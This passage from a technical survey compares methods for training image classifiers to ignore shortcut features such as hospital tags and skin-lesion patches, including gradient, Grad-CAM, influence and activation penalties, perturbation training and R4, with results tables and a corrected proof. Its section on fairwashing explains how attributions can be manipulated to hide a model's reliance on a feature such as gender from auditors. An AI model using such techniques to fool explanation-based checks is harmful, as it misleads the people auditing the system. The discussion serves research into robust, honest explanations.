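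CDEP did not correct a shortcut that nobody had marked. Doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion they believe is cancer, and by the researchers' rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained some kind of measuring tool. Heatmaps suggested that the network used the ruler both with and without CDEP.

### Attributions and activations from later layers

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers (activations) that shows where its pattern occurs, and later layers look for patterns in the channels of earlier ones. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, computes an attribution from the channels of a late layer instead of from the pixels:

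map = ReLU(Σₘ αₘ · Aₘ)

Here Aₘ is the grid for channel m, and αₘ is the gradient of the class's raw score with respect to that grid, averaged over the grid's positions. In 2020 Schramowski and colleagues replaced the input gradient in the 2017 loss with this map, as Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues recount in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022).

Multiplying by the activation lets Grad-CAM detect some dependence that the input gradient misses. If the two ReLU units in the flat example are channels of the chosen layer, their activations at t = 1 are 2 and 1 and their weights are 4 and −4. The map at the tag is then 4·2 − 4·1 = 4, the same score that contextual decomposition gives. This fails if a later layer flattens the response, because the weights αₘ are then zero and so is the map.

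The map is coarse because the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 14 by 14. Each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels and draws on an even larger area. A small tag next to the edge of a lung can share a cell with it, and the penalty then applies to both. The outer ReLU also removes evidence against a class. If a skin patch pushes the model towards predicting "benign", it would not appear in the map for "malignant", so developers need to penalise the map for the class that the shortcut supports.

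Training with a Grad-CAM penalty still requires second derivatives, but only through the layers after the chosen one, so it takes less computation than a penalty at the pixels. Using Grad-CAM also limits the method to convolutional networks, and it may miss some of the reliance that should be penalised. In Friedrich and colleagues' example image from Decoy MNIST, Grad-CAM did not highlight the grey square for a network trained on labels alone, even though that network's test accuracy showed that it relied on the squares.

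In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni penalise activations instead of gradients. For each of several layers, they sum the activations over all channels, shrink the mask to the size of the layer's grid and add up the values inside the mask. The penalty is the average of these sums across layers. They first widen the marked region by one pixel on each side to catch influence that spreads from the marked pixels to their neighbours.

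They developed this method because they saw planted text tags reappear in the deeper layers of networks trained with penalties on input gradients. They also prove that, in a ReLU network, reducing the activations that a pixel can reach is enough to bring its gradient to zero, because an inactive unit passes nothing on. But activations don't show whether the output depends on a tag, so this penalty would suppress a unit that responds strongly to a tag even if later layers ignore it.

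The activation penalty takes much less time and memory than the gradient penalty. On a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory, VGG-16 completed 12.1 training steps a second without a penalty, 11.8 with the activation penalty and 2.6 with the gradient penalty. It used 4.4 gigabytes of memory both without a penalty and with the activation penalty, and 9.7 with the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty therefore slowed training by a factor of more than four, well above the factor of about 2.5 that Etmann's count of operations predicts for deep networks and the 2.3 measured on skin images. The smaller ResNet-18 slowed by a factor of about three. The slowdown evidently depends on the network and the software as well as on the number of operations.

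### Influence functions

An input gradient describes a trained model and treats its parameters as fixed. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, wanted a penalty that also reflects how a training example shapes the model. They started from influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a model's parameters would change if someone altered one training example slightly and trained the model again. Leaving out the sign, as they do, the influence of input j is

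H⁻¹ · ∂/∂xⱼ ∇θL

where L is the loss on the example, ∇θL is its gradient with respect to the parameters and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of parameters. A network with a million parameters would have a Hessian with a trillion entries. Shao and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which amounts to leaving it out. What remains no longer estimates the result of retraining. It gives, up to sign and scale, the effect of changing the pixel on a single step of gradient descent.

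They sum this quantity over the parameters to get one number Iₙⱼ for each input j of example n, and multiply it by the gradient from the 2017 loss, here called Gₙⱼ. Their penalty is

Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · Iₙⱼ · Gₙⱼ)²

They also allow mask entries of −1 for inputs that the model should favour, but the formula as printed squares the mask, so −1 would have the same effect as 1.

The multiplication makes this penalty zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it would miss the flat tag, as the 2017 penalty does. The extra factor also changes how strongly the penalty acts on different examples. In the two-input logistic model from the previous section, with weights (1, 3) at x = (1, 1), the influence of the marked input is 0.088 and its gradient is −2.89, so the penalty is 0.065, against 8.36 for the 2017 version. The influence is small because it derives from the loss, which changes little with any input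 once the model is confident and correct. Because this penalty's values were so small, Zhang and colleagues searched for strengths between 1 and a billion, compared with between a billionth and 1 for the gradient penalty.

Shao and colleagues argue that the product gives sharper attributions near the decision boundary, and show this in plots of two-dimensional data. On Decoy MNIST, their penalty reached good test accuracy in fewer passes over the data than the gradient penalty. The full run took nine minutes instead of seven, but the network had only two hidden layers, of ten and five units.

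This penalty takes more time and memory to train with on larger networks. It already contains a second derivative, taken once with respect to an input and once with respect to a parameter, and training has to differentiate it again. In the timings by Zhang and colleagues, VGG-16 trained at 1.7 steps a second with this penalty. DenseNet-121, a deeper network, ran out of memory at the batch size used for the other methods. Friedrich and colleagues had to cap the loss to keep training from breaking down.

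### Changing the examples instead of the loss

Teso and Kersting's 2019 method, CAIPI, adds training examples instead of changing the loss. When a person marks a region as irrelevant, CAIPI copies the example, alters the marked region, keeps the correct label and adds the copy to the training set. This is a simple form of perturbation training. The next section covers other forms, which add noise or search for the most harmful alteration.

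The logistic model shows why this method works. The original example was x = (1, 1) with the label yes, and weights of (1, 3) and (4, 0) fitted it equally well. A copy with the marked input changed to −1 has a cross-entropy of 2.13 under the weights (1, 3) and 0.018 under (4, 0), so the ordinary loss now separates the two models. Because the change to the marked input is large, the loss can penalise reliance on that input even when the model's response is flat around the original value. The method also works for models that have no gradients, such as decision trees.

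Friedrich and colleagues list three ways to alter the region: replace its values with random ones, with a fixed alternative, or with the same region's values in other training examples of the same class. The last would achieve nothing on the nine-pixel X-rays from the first section, because every sick patient in the training data has a white tag, so the copied values would match the originals.

The originals also stay in the training set, so copies weaken the shortcut but don't remove it. If each image in Decoy MNIST gets one copy whose square has a shade drawn at random from the ten, the shade still matches the digit in 55% of the training images, and using it can still lower the network's loss when the handwriting is unclear. More copies reduce this share but lengthen training. Friedrich and colleagues found that adding copies required considerably more marked examples than the gradient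 penalty, and they suggest combining it with a penalty.

Covering the marked region with a uniform colour seems simpler still and keeps the model from using the pixels underneath, but the model can learn to use the cover as a shortcut instead. In the ISIC images, grey boxes over the patches would appear in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones, so a box would reveal the label as well as the patch did. Developers can avoid this by also covering areas of similar size, shape and position in images without patches, at the risk of covering parts of some lesions.

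A model trained on covered images also needs covered images in use, so a person or a program must supply a mask for every new patient. Without a mask, the tag stays visible, and the model was not trained on images with visible tags. Penalties and altered copies need masks only during training.

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows one way around this for large pretrained models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. It cites earlier evidence that masking the background helps image classifiers in unfamiliar settings, but it guides the model's attention instead of covering parts of the image. A small separate network, trained on frames that people have annotated, predicts a mask of the parts of a scene that matter for the task. While the robot's model adapts to a new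 task, an extra loss term pulls its attention (the weights with which it draws on different patches of the image) towards those parts. The term is the squared distance between these weights and the mask, each scaled to add up to 1. After training, the robot runs on ordinary camera images with no mask.

The gradient of the extra term opposed the task's gradient in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps. In those steps, Sun and colleagues removed the opposing part of the extra term's gradient. Without this correction, training became unstable.

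They tested a model called π0.5 on a physical robot arm, with 30 attempts per task and condition. When they placed unneeded furniture parts in view, success at assembling a drawer rose from 30% with ordinary training to 67% with the attention term. In familiar scenes it rose from 73% to 83%. Success also rose on the other four physical tasks, with and without distractions. They compared the attention term only with ordinary training, so the results don't show whether guiding attention works better than covering the background. The masks also mark what is relevant, which takes annotators more work than marking a known shortcut. *Interpretations are useful* cautions that attention is often not the same as an explanation, since a model can attend to a patch without relying on it.

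### Six methods compared

In most papers in this field, researchers compare their own method with one or two others under settings they chose. Friedrich and colleagues trained models with six methods under the same conditions. Five are described above: the gradient penalty, the Grad-CAM penalty, the influence penalty, CDEP and altered copies. The sixth, HINT, rewards attribution on relevant regions instead of penalising it on irrelevant ones.

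They used three datasets. Decoy MNIST has the grey squares described earlier, and Decoy Fashion-MNIST adds the same squares to small pictures of clothing. The third dataset contains skin lesion images from ISIC 2019, with patched images removed from the test set. They used a small convolutional network for the first two datasets and VGG-16 for the third. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

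| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no squares in the data | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| Standard training | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Influence penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Altered copies | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

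No method is best on all three datasets. The influence penalty is slightly ahead on Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty leads on the clothing images, and nothing beats standard training on the skin lesions. But the gradient penalty, the oldest method in the table, is within 0.3 points of the best result on every dataset. Bias probably doesn't explain its good results, because members of the group that ran the comparison had developed three of its rivals (the Grad-CAM penalty, the influence penalty and altered copies).

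On skin images, the gradient penalty cut AUC from 0.87 to 0.75 in the CDEP paper but left accuracy practically unchanged in the study by Friedrich and colleagues. Both studies trained on 16 images at a time, but Friedrich and colleagues used a different optimiser and a learning rate a hundred times as high. The earlier failure was therefore probably due more to the settings than to the method. CDEP's small advantage did not reappear either, although the two studies used different editions of the data and different measures. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that other shortcuts remained in the images. After they penalised the patches, heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs.

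Two further tests exposed weaknesses in CDEP and the influence penalty. In one, the researchers moved the marks to a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge of the image that touched neither the square nor the digit. These marks contain no useful information, so accuracy should match that of standard training. With CDEP, accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose by 17.8 points, almost as much as with correct marks (18.2), so its benefit there seems to depend little on what people mark. With the influence penalty, accuracy fell by 22.1 points on Decoy MNIST and 37.3 on the clothing images. The gradient penalty changed accuracy by 3.3 and 1.4 points.

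In the other test, they trained a network on labels alone for 50 passes over the data, until it relied on the squares, and then switched on each method. This is closer to practice, where people usually discover a shortcut in a finished model. All the methods except CDEP and the influence penalty restored test accuracy. Under the gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before recovering, which the researchers attributed to a need for more tuning.

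Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the marked region each trained network still appeared to use. They computed an attribution map, counted a pixel as active if its score exceeded a threshold, and reported the percentage of the marked region that was active. They did this with input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. None of the methods had used LIME in training. The table shows the results for Decoy MNIST.

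| Method | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Influence penalty | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| Altered copies | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

The gradient penalty and the Grad-CAM penalty each do best on the attribution they penalise. Scores on the other attributions also fall, but by a smaller proportion. The paper states that all the methods lower these scores on every dataset, but its figures include exceptions. For example, CDEP raised the LIME score on the skin lesions from 63.6 to 67.4. The Grad-CAM penalty had the lowest score there on all three attributions but did not improve accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty removed every trace of the square from the input gradients and restored full test accuracy, yet about a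 third of the square was still active under LIME.

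## Can a model still use a marked region when its attribution there is near zero?

A model can depend entirely on a marked input and still have an input gradient of exactly zero there on every training example. Suppose again that the hospital tag, here called s, is white (1) for every sick patient in the training data and missing (0) for every healthy one. Take a model that computes

log-odds = 5·f(s) − 2.5, where f(s) = 3s² − 2s³

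The curve f rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1. The model therefore gives patients with the tag a 92% probability of pneumonia and patients without it 8%, regardless of what the lung shows. But the slope of f is 6s(1 − s), which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the gradient penalty is zero on the whole training set. The cross-entropy is the same as for the good model that relies only on the lung. Both terms are therefore equal for the two models, yet this one gives a sick patient at a hospital without tags an 8% probability of pneumonia.

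The model is locally insensitive to the tag, because darkening a white tag by a tenth lowers the probability by only about one percentage point. An expert who marks the tag wants global insensitivity, meaning that no value of the tag should change the answer, but the gradient penalty discourages only local sensitivity at the training examples.

### Attributions can change while predictions stay the same

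Input gradients can differ greatly between two images that look the same and get the same prediction. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues altered photographs almost imperceptibly until the attribution matched a picture of their choice. In one example, the heatmap spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They repeated this with VGG-16 on 100 random images for each of six attribution methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001.

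Dombrowski and colleagues trace the effect to curvature. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the input gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the output. They prove that, in a network with smooth units, the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. ReLU units create kinks in the surface, where the curvature is infinite. When they replaced these units with a smooth approximation while computing the attribution, they largely recovered the original heatmaps.

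One can also change the model instead of the images, which is closer to what an explanation penalty does. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) make the common assumption that real data vary in far fewer directions than they have inputs. A model's outputs on the data then determine its gradient only in those directions. For any classifier, there is therefore another that gives the same output on all the data but has almost any chosen attribution. If attributions are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the average squared gap between the attribution and its target is at most d/D, where d is the number of directions in which the data vary and D is the number of inputs.

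The curve f is a simple example of this. The functions s and 3s² − 2s³ agree at 0 and 1, the only values in the data, but at both points the first has slope 1 and the second has slope 0. If the training images contained tags of every brightness in between, the two functions would no longer agree on the data.

To build such a classifier in practice, Anders and colleagues train a new model with a two-term loss. One term keeps the new model's outputs close to those of the original model, and the other pulls its attributions towards the target. If the labels replace the original outputs and the target is zero in the marked region, this loss becomes an explanation penalty. A loss of this form can therefore either remove a model's reliance on a feature or hide it, depending on the solution that training finds.

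In one of their examples, a bank's model scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 400 to the weight on income and −1,000 to the weight on taxes without changing any real applicant's score. Income and taxes now each make a far larger contribution than gender, although gender still decides most cases. This would mislead someone who compares contributions in a bar chart, but the gradient penalty would still apply because the gradient for gender is still 0.9. To avoid the penalty, the bank would have to move the weight to an unmarked input that duplicates gender in the data, such as the applicant's title.

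These results show what is possible, and ordinary training may work better, though there is some evidence that it doesn't always. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained text classifiers to match people's highlights and measured reliance with attribution methods other than the one used in training. They concluded that earlier work had overstated the link between guiding an attribution and changing what the classifier relies on. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) raises a similar concern that a model can have consistent attributions under geometric transformations of an image and still be sensitive to those transformations.

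### Why the gradient penalty needs a smooth model

Hidden dependence requires the model's response to bend. If we measure bending by the integral of the squared second derivative, the 0-to-1 curve with zero slope at both ends that bends the least is 3s² − 2s³, with a value of 12. A model that relies on the lung can use a straight line, which has zero bending. A strong enough preference for smooth functions would therefore lead training to the lung. Without that preference, the gradient penalty does not favour the lung.

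*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* develops this argument for Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and fitting it to data gives an average function that passes near the observations. Its length scales determine how far an input must move before the function can change much. The theorem concerns a regression task with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is the shortcut. Both length scales have the same prior distribution, and r is the expected value of one divided by the squared length scale. A small r means smooth functions. The fit also treats the gradient with respect to x₂ as observed to be zero at every training example, which is the best result the gradient penalty could achieve. The theorem states that

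f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 2δ · r · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

where Θ hides constant factors. The paper's reading is that the output can still change with the shortcut unless r is very small. Since developers don't have a separate smoothness setting for each input of a neural network, they would have to smooth the whole model, including its response to core features.

The inequality works better as an intuition than as an exact bound. Its right-hand side grows without limit, while the average function of this Gaussian process flattens out far from the data. The proof also multiplies inequalities by fitted coefficients, which can be negative, and a negative coefficient would reverse the inequality.

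A small experiment supports the intuition. The researchers fitted a three-layer network to points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate as the shortcut. When they used the gradient penalty but did not penalise large parameters, the decision boundary was vertical near the training points but curved elsewhere. A strong penalty on large parameters straightened it.

The gradient penalty itself can also cause smoothing. Training can shrink the gradients for the marked inputs by shrinking them for all inputs, so the penalty can also weaken the model's response to core features.

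### Three forms of perturbation training

The paper's alternative is to change the marked inputs during training and require the right answer anyway. Its loss for one example is

loss = ℓ(x, y) + α · max ℓ(x + m·ε, y)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, m is the mask and α is a weight. The maximum covers every change ε that moves each marked input by at most κ.

The size of κ matters a great deal, because a small perturbation would miss the dependence almost as completely as the gradient does. For a tagged patient and the curve f, the cross-entropy is 0.08. If the tag's brightness has to stay between 0 and 1, the worst change raises the cross-entropy to 0.09 with κ = 0.1, to 0.69 with κ = 0.5 and to 2.58 with κ = 1.

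Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the researchers tried three substitutes:

- **Random noise** replaces the maximum with an average over random changes to the marked region.
- **Worst-case search** looks for the most harmful change by repeatedly moving the marked inputs in the direction that raises the loss. The researchers used seven steps. The search can miss the worst change, and because it follows gradients, it makes no progress from a point where the gradient is zero. On the curve f, it would have to start slightly away from s = 1.
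- **Interval bounds** replace each marked input with a range, and carry the ranges through the network layer by layer. Training then uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others.

Interval bounds never miss a harmful change, but they can greatly overestimate how much the output can change. In the term 4 · [ReLU(2t) − ReLU(2t − 1)] from the previous section, with t between 0 and 1, the first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so it bounds their difference between −1 and 2 and the whole term between −4 and 8. The true range is 0 to 4. These errors build up over layers, and the paper recommends interval bounds only for small networks.

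A second theorem suggests why perturbation training needs less smoothing. It bounds the change in output by a multiple of r·C, where C measures the largest distance, along the shortcut's axis, from any input to the nearest one with a low loss. Successful perturbation training reduces C, so r doesn't have to be small.

On ISIC, worst-case search took 4.9 times as long as standard training and interval bounds took 2.2 times as long. Adding the gradient penalty raised these figures to 7.0 and 3.5.

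### Random noise fails when many inputs carry the shortcut

The same paper includes a simple calculation that exposes a weakness of random noise. A linear model has to predict y from D irrelevant inputs, each exactly equal to y, and one core feature that equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant input. The best weights are then K/(K + D) for the core feature and 1/(K + D) for each irrelevant input. With K = 10, this gives:

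| Irrelevant inputs | Weight on the core feature | Total weight on irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The noise on different inputs partly cancels when the model averages them. The average of ninety noisy inputs has an error variance of 1/90, well below the core feature's 1/10, so the model relies on the average. Stronger noise would make the model rely more on the core feature, whose weight for ninety irrelevant inputs would be 0.50 if the noise variance were 9 instead of 1.

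The calculation leaves out the loss on the unaltered example, which the full method includes. The irrelevant inputs are perfect predictors on unaltered examples, so including that loss reduces the core feature's weight further. With ninety irrelevant inputs and both losses counted equally, the weight falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

The gradient penalty has the same weakness, because it barely penalises a large effect spread over many small weights. In linear regression with squared error, adding noise of variance σ² to the marked inputs raises the expected loss by σ² times the sum of their squared weights, which is exactly a gradient penalty of strength σ². One weight of 0.9 adds 0.81 to that sum, whereas ninety weights of 0.01 add only 0.009. An exact worst-case search would avoid the problem in a linear model. The worst change moves every marked input by κ in the harmful direction, which changes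 the output by κ times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum is 0.9 in both cases. In a neural network the search is inexact, and the researchers expect it to get harder as the marked region grows.

### Results on four datasets

The researchers compared these methods on four sets of images. They built a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which a coloured decoy fills half of the image and reveals the digit. The plant images show healthy and diseased leaves lying on a nutrient medium that standard networks had used as a shortcut. The masks cover everything outside the leaf, and the test images have a uniform background. The ISIC masks cover the coloured patches. From Salient ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs with irrelevant regions marked, the experiment used about 600 images in six classes.

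They also included group distributionally robust optimisation (G-DRO), which uses no masks. It uses a group label for each example and trains the model to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. It needs training data in which some groups lack the shortcut.

The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The groups are the classes for Decoy MNIST and the plants, and combinations of diagnosis and patch for ISIC. For Salient ImageNet, the second number is relative core sensitivity, which compares the effect of adding noise to core regions with that of adding it to irrelevant ones, and is at best 100. The first three columns are averages over three runs.

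| Training | ISIC | Plants | Decoy MNIST | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.3 / 55.9 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 15.1 / 10.5 | 96.4 / 47.9 |
| G-DRO | 66.6 / 58.5 | 74.2 / 58.0 | 64.1 / 28.1 | – |
| Gradient penalty | 76.4 / 60.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 72.5 / 46.2 | 88.3 / 52.5 |
| CDEP | 73.4 / 60.9 | 67.9 / 54.2 | 14.5 / 10.0 | – |
| Random noise | 77.1 / 55.2 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 29.5 / 19.5 | – |
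| Worst-case search | 78.7 / 64.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 67.6 / 51.4 | 93.8 / 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 75.1 / 64.2 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 68.1 / 47.6 | – |
| Search + gradient penalty | 79.6 / 67.5 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 96.9 / 95.8 | 94.6 / 65.0 |
| Intervals + gradient penalty | 78.4 / 65.2 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 96.9 / 95.0 | – |

Combining a perturbation method with the gradient penalty gives the best worst-group accuracy on the first three datasets and the highest core sensitivity on the fourth. The gain is very large on Decoy MNIST but uncertain on ISIC, where the gradient penalty's worst-group accuracy has a standard deviation of 7.4 points, about equal to its gap from the best result.

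The Decoy MNIST scores also benefited from information that a hospital would rarely have. The researchers chose each method's settings using validation images whose decoys, like those in the test images, pointed to a different digit, so they could pick the settings that worked best when the shortcut failed. The G-DRO scores on this dataset are also doubtful, because an appendix reports exactly the same averages and standard deviations for the gradient penalty at a strength of 10. One of the two entries is probably a copying error.

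The researchers measured the gradients of two of the trained Decoy MNIST networks, which had similar accuracy. The median size of the gradient in the decoy half was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with interval bounds, almost 3,000 times as large. But the gradient in the decoy half was about 26% of the gradient elsewhere under the gradient penalty, and only 5% under interval bounds, because the gradient penalty had also flattened the network's response to the digit. A near-zero gradient in the marked region is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the region, unless it is compared with the gradient on core features.

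Other tests on the same networks support the distinction between local and global insensitivity. With worst-case search, average accuracy on Decoy MNIST was 19.1% when each input could move by up to 0.1, 62.5% when the limit was 1, and 74.6% when it was 2. On the plants, the researchers tested three increasing levels of background noise. Worst-group accuracy under the gradient penalty fell from 66.1% at the weakest level to 53.4% and then 34.8%. With worst-case search added, accuracy fell less, from 67.2% to 60.6% and then 50.8%.

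On ISIC, higher worst-group accuracy came with more missed cancers. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. Search combined with the gradient penalty reached 69.6% on these benign lesions and 70.4% on cancers. Every mask-based method found fewer cancers than standard training, although cancer accuracy varied widely between runs.

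The networks also continued to use the patches. When the researchers covered the patches on benign images with an average colour, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with worst-case search and from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with interval bounds. Adding the gradient penalty to interval bounds made little difference, as accuracy still fell from 99.6% to 82.5%. The scores on covered images had standard deviations of 10 to 17 points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Part of the fall could also come from the covering itself, which the networks had not seen in training.

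### Penalising the largest gradient near each example

Another response is to keep the gradient penalty but apply it across a neighbourhood of each example. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), which trains models to keep their attributions stable, suggested that stable attributions might help against shortcuts. It also reported that its attribution term was still large when training ended, a sign that such objectives are hard to optimise.

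Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combine this idea with masks in a method they call R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Their loss is

loss = ℓ(x, y) + λ · max ‖m · ∇f(x + m·ξ)‖

where ∇f is the input gradient and the maximum covers changes ξ to the marked region of size less than ε. The penalty is the largest gradient that the marked inputs have anywhere in this neighbourhood.

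The slope of f is zero at s = 1, but it reaches 0.54 for tags between 0.9 and 1, and 1.5 for tags between 0.5 and 1. Any curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1 must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere. If ε is slightly more than 0.5, the neighbourhoods of the two training values cover the whole range, so the penalty applies wherever the curve climbs. If ε is 0.1, the curve can stay flat near both values and climb in between.

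Finding the true maximum is infeasible for most networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it with three methods that mirror those used in perturbation training. Rand-R4 samples random changes to the marked region and keeps the largest value. Adv-R4 searches step by step for a change that makes the value large. Cert-R4 computes a range for every gradient by carrying ranges through the forward and backward passes. Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 can underestimate the maximum, whereas Cert-R4 can only overestimate it.

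The loss penalises the size of the gradient, but the published formulas for all three approximations measure how much the gradient changes between the original input and the altered one. A linear model with a weight of 5 on the tag has a gradient of 5 everywhere, so the change is zero and the formulas alone wouldn't penalise it for relying on the tag. Adding the ordinary gradient penalty would fix this, because the size of the gradient at an altered input can't exceed its size at the original plus the size of the change.

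### A wrong step in the proof

Ghitu and colleagues support R4 with a bound on how much the output can change. If the gradient in the marked region is at most δ everywhere within distance ε of an example, they claim that changing the marked inputs within that distance changes the output by at most

δ · ε · (1 + ε/2)

Their proof splits the change into a part that depends on the gradient and a remainder that depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the inputs. They then state that a bound of δ on the gradient is also a bound on the Hessian. This is false, because between 0 and 1 the slope of f never exceeds 1.5, but its second derivative, 6 − 12s, has a magnitude of 6 at both ends.

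The bound still holds, and the mean value theorem directly gives a tighter one. Under this theorem, a function's values at two points differ by the distance between the points times the slope somewhere between them. The straight line from the example to the altered input lies within the neighbourhood, so the slope along it is at most δ and the output changes by at most δ·ε. (A ReLU network has kinks where the slope jumps, but adding up the straight pieces gives the same bound.) For the curve f, starting from s = 1 with ε = 0.5, the tighter bound is 0.75, compared with the published bound of 0.94 and an actual change of 0.5.

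The error affects Ghitu and colleagues' comparison of R4 with earlier methods. A limit on the gradient throughout the neighbourhood is enough to limit the change in output without any second-order term, and interval bounds limit that change by themselves. Their argument that combining interval bounds with the gradient penalty overlooks the second-order remainder, which R4 controls, is therefore no reason to expect R4 to do better.

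For their other argument, they use linear regression with k marked inputs and derive a limit on the marked weights that grows with the square root of k under interval bounds but not under R4. That growth comes from a loose derivation, since the worst change in a linear model gives a limit that doesn't depend on k. The gradient of a linear model is also the same everywhere, so looking for the largest one nearby adds nothing to the ordinary gradient penalty. Experiments are needed to determine whether R4 is better in practice.

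### How R4 performs on images

The experiments use three of the same image collections, plus a version of Decoy MNIST with small patches in the corners and Decoy DERM, a new dataset that adds coloured corner patches to images of skin lesions. The smoothed gradient penalty penalises the gradient averaged over several noisy copies of each image. The table gives worst-group accuracy with its standard deviation across runs, except for Salient ImageNet, where it gives relative core sensitivity.

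| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plants | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 | 48.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 | 51.6 |
| Smoothed gradient penalty | 85.3 ± 1.9 | 70.8 ± 7.1 | 64.6 ± 10.5 | 61.9 ± 24.5 | 53.4 |
| Interval bounds | 83.7 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 9.6 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 | – |
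| Intervals + gradient penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 | – |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 | 68.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 | – |

Ghitu and colleagues describe R4 as better than earlier methods on all datasets, but this holds only if you pick the best R4 variant for each dataset. Cert-R4 leads clearly on Decoy MNIST and also leads on Decoy DERM and the plants dataset. On ISIC, its worst-group accuracy nearly equals that of interval bounds with the gradient penalty, and its average accuracy of 85.4% is slightly below the 86.2% of the smoothed gradient penalty.

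Rand-R4 does best on ISIC, but on the plant data it falls almost ten points behind the combination of interval bounds and the gradient penalty, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Its average accuracy on the plant data is 67.2%, below the 70.8% of standard training. Adv-R4 comes second on the plant data but is behind both interval methods on ISIC. The smoothed gradient penalty does little better than the ordinary one in most columns, so averaging over nearby gradients seems less effective than finding the largest one.

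Ghitu and colleagues also calculated how much each network's gradients could vary when the inputs change. On Decoy MNIST, the variation in the marked region was 2.4% of the variation in the rest of the image for Cert-R4, and 53.6% for interval bounds with the gradient penalty. This test favours Cert-R4, because it uses the same kind of interval bounds as Cert-R4's training. On ISIC, the ordinary gradient penalty had by far the smallest variation in the marked region, but nearly as little in the rest of the image, and its worst-group accuracy was lower than that of every method except standard training. The researchers conclude that this network had learned little from any region, which agrees with the gradients measured on the earlier Decoy MNIST networks.

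Their results also support the claim that gradient penalties depend on smoothing. On Decoy MNIST, the worst-group accuracy of the ordinary gradient penalty dropped quickly when the researchers moved the penalty on large parameters away from its tuned value. Cert-R4 worked without any penalty on large parameters, but its accuracy dropped rapidly when they added or removed layers. They did not report Cert-R4 for Salient ImageNet, where they used the larger ResNet-18. A developer with a large pretrained network would probably have to use Rand-R4 or Adv-R4, which offer no guarantee.

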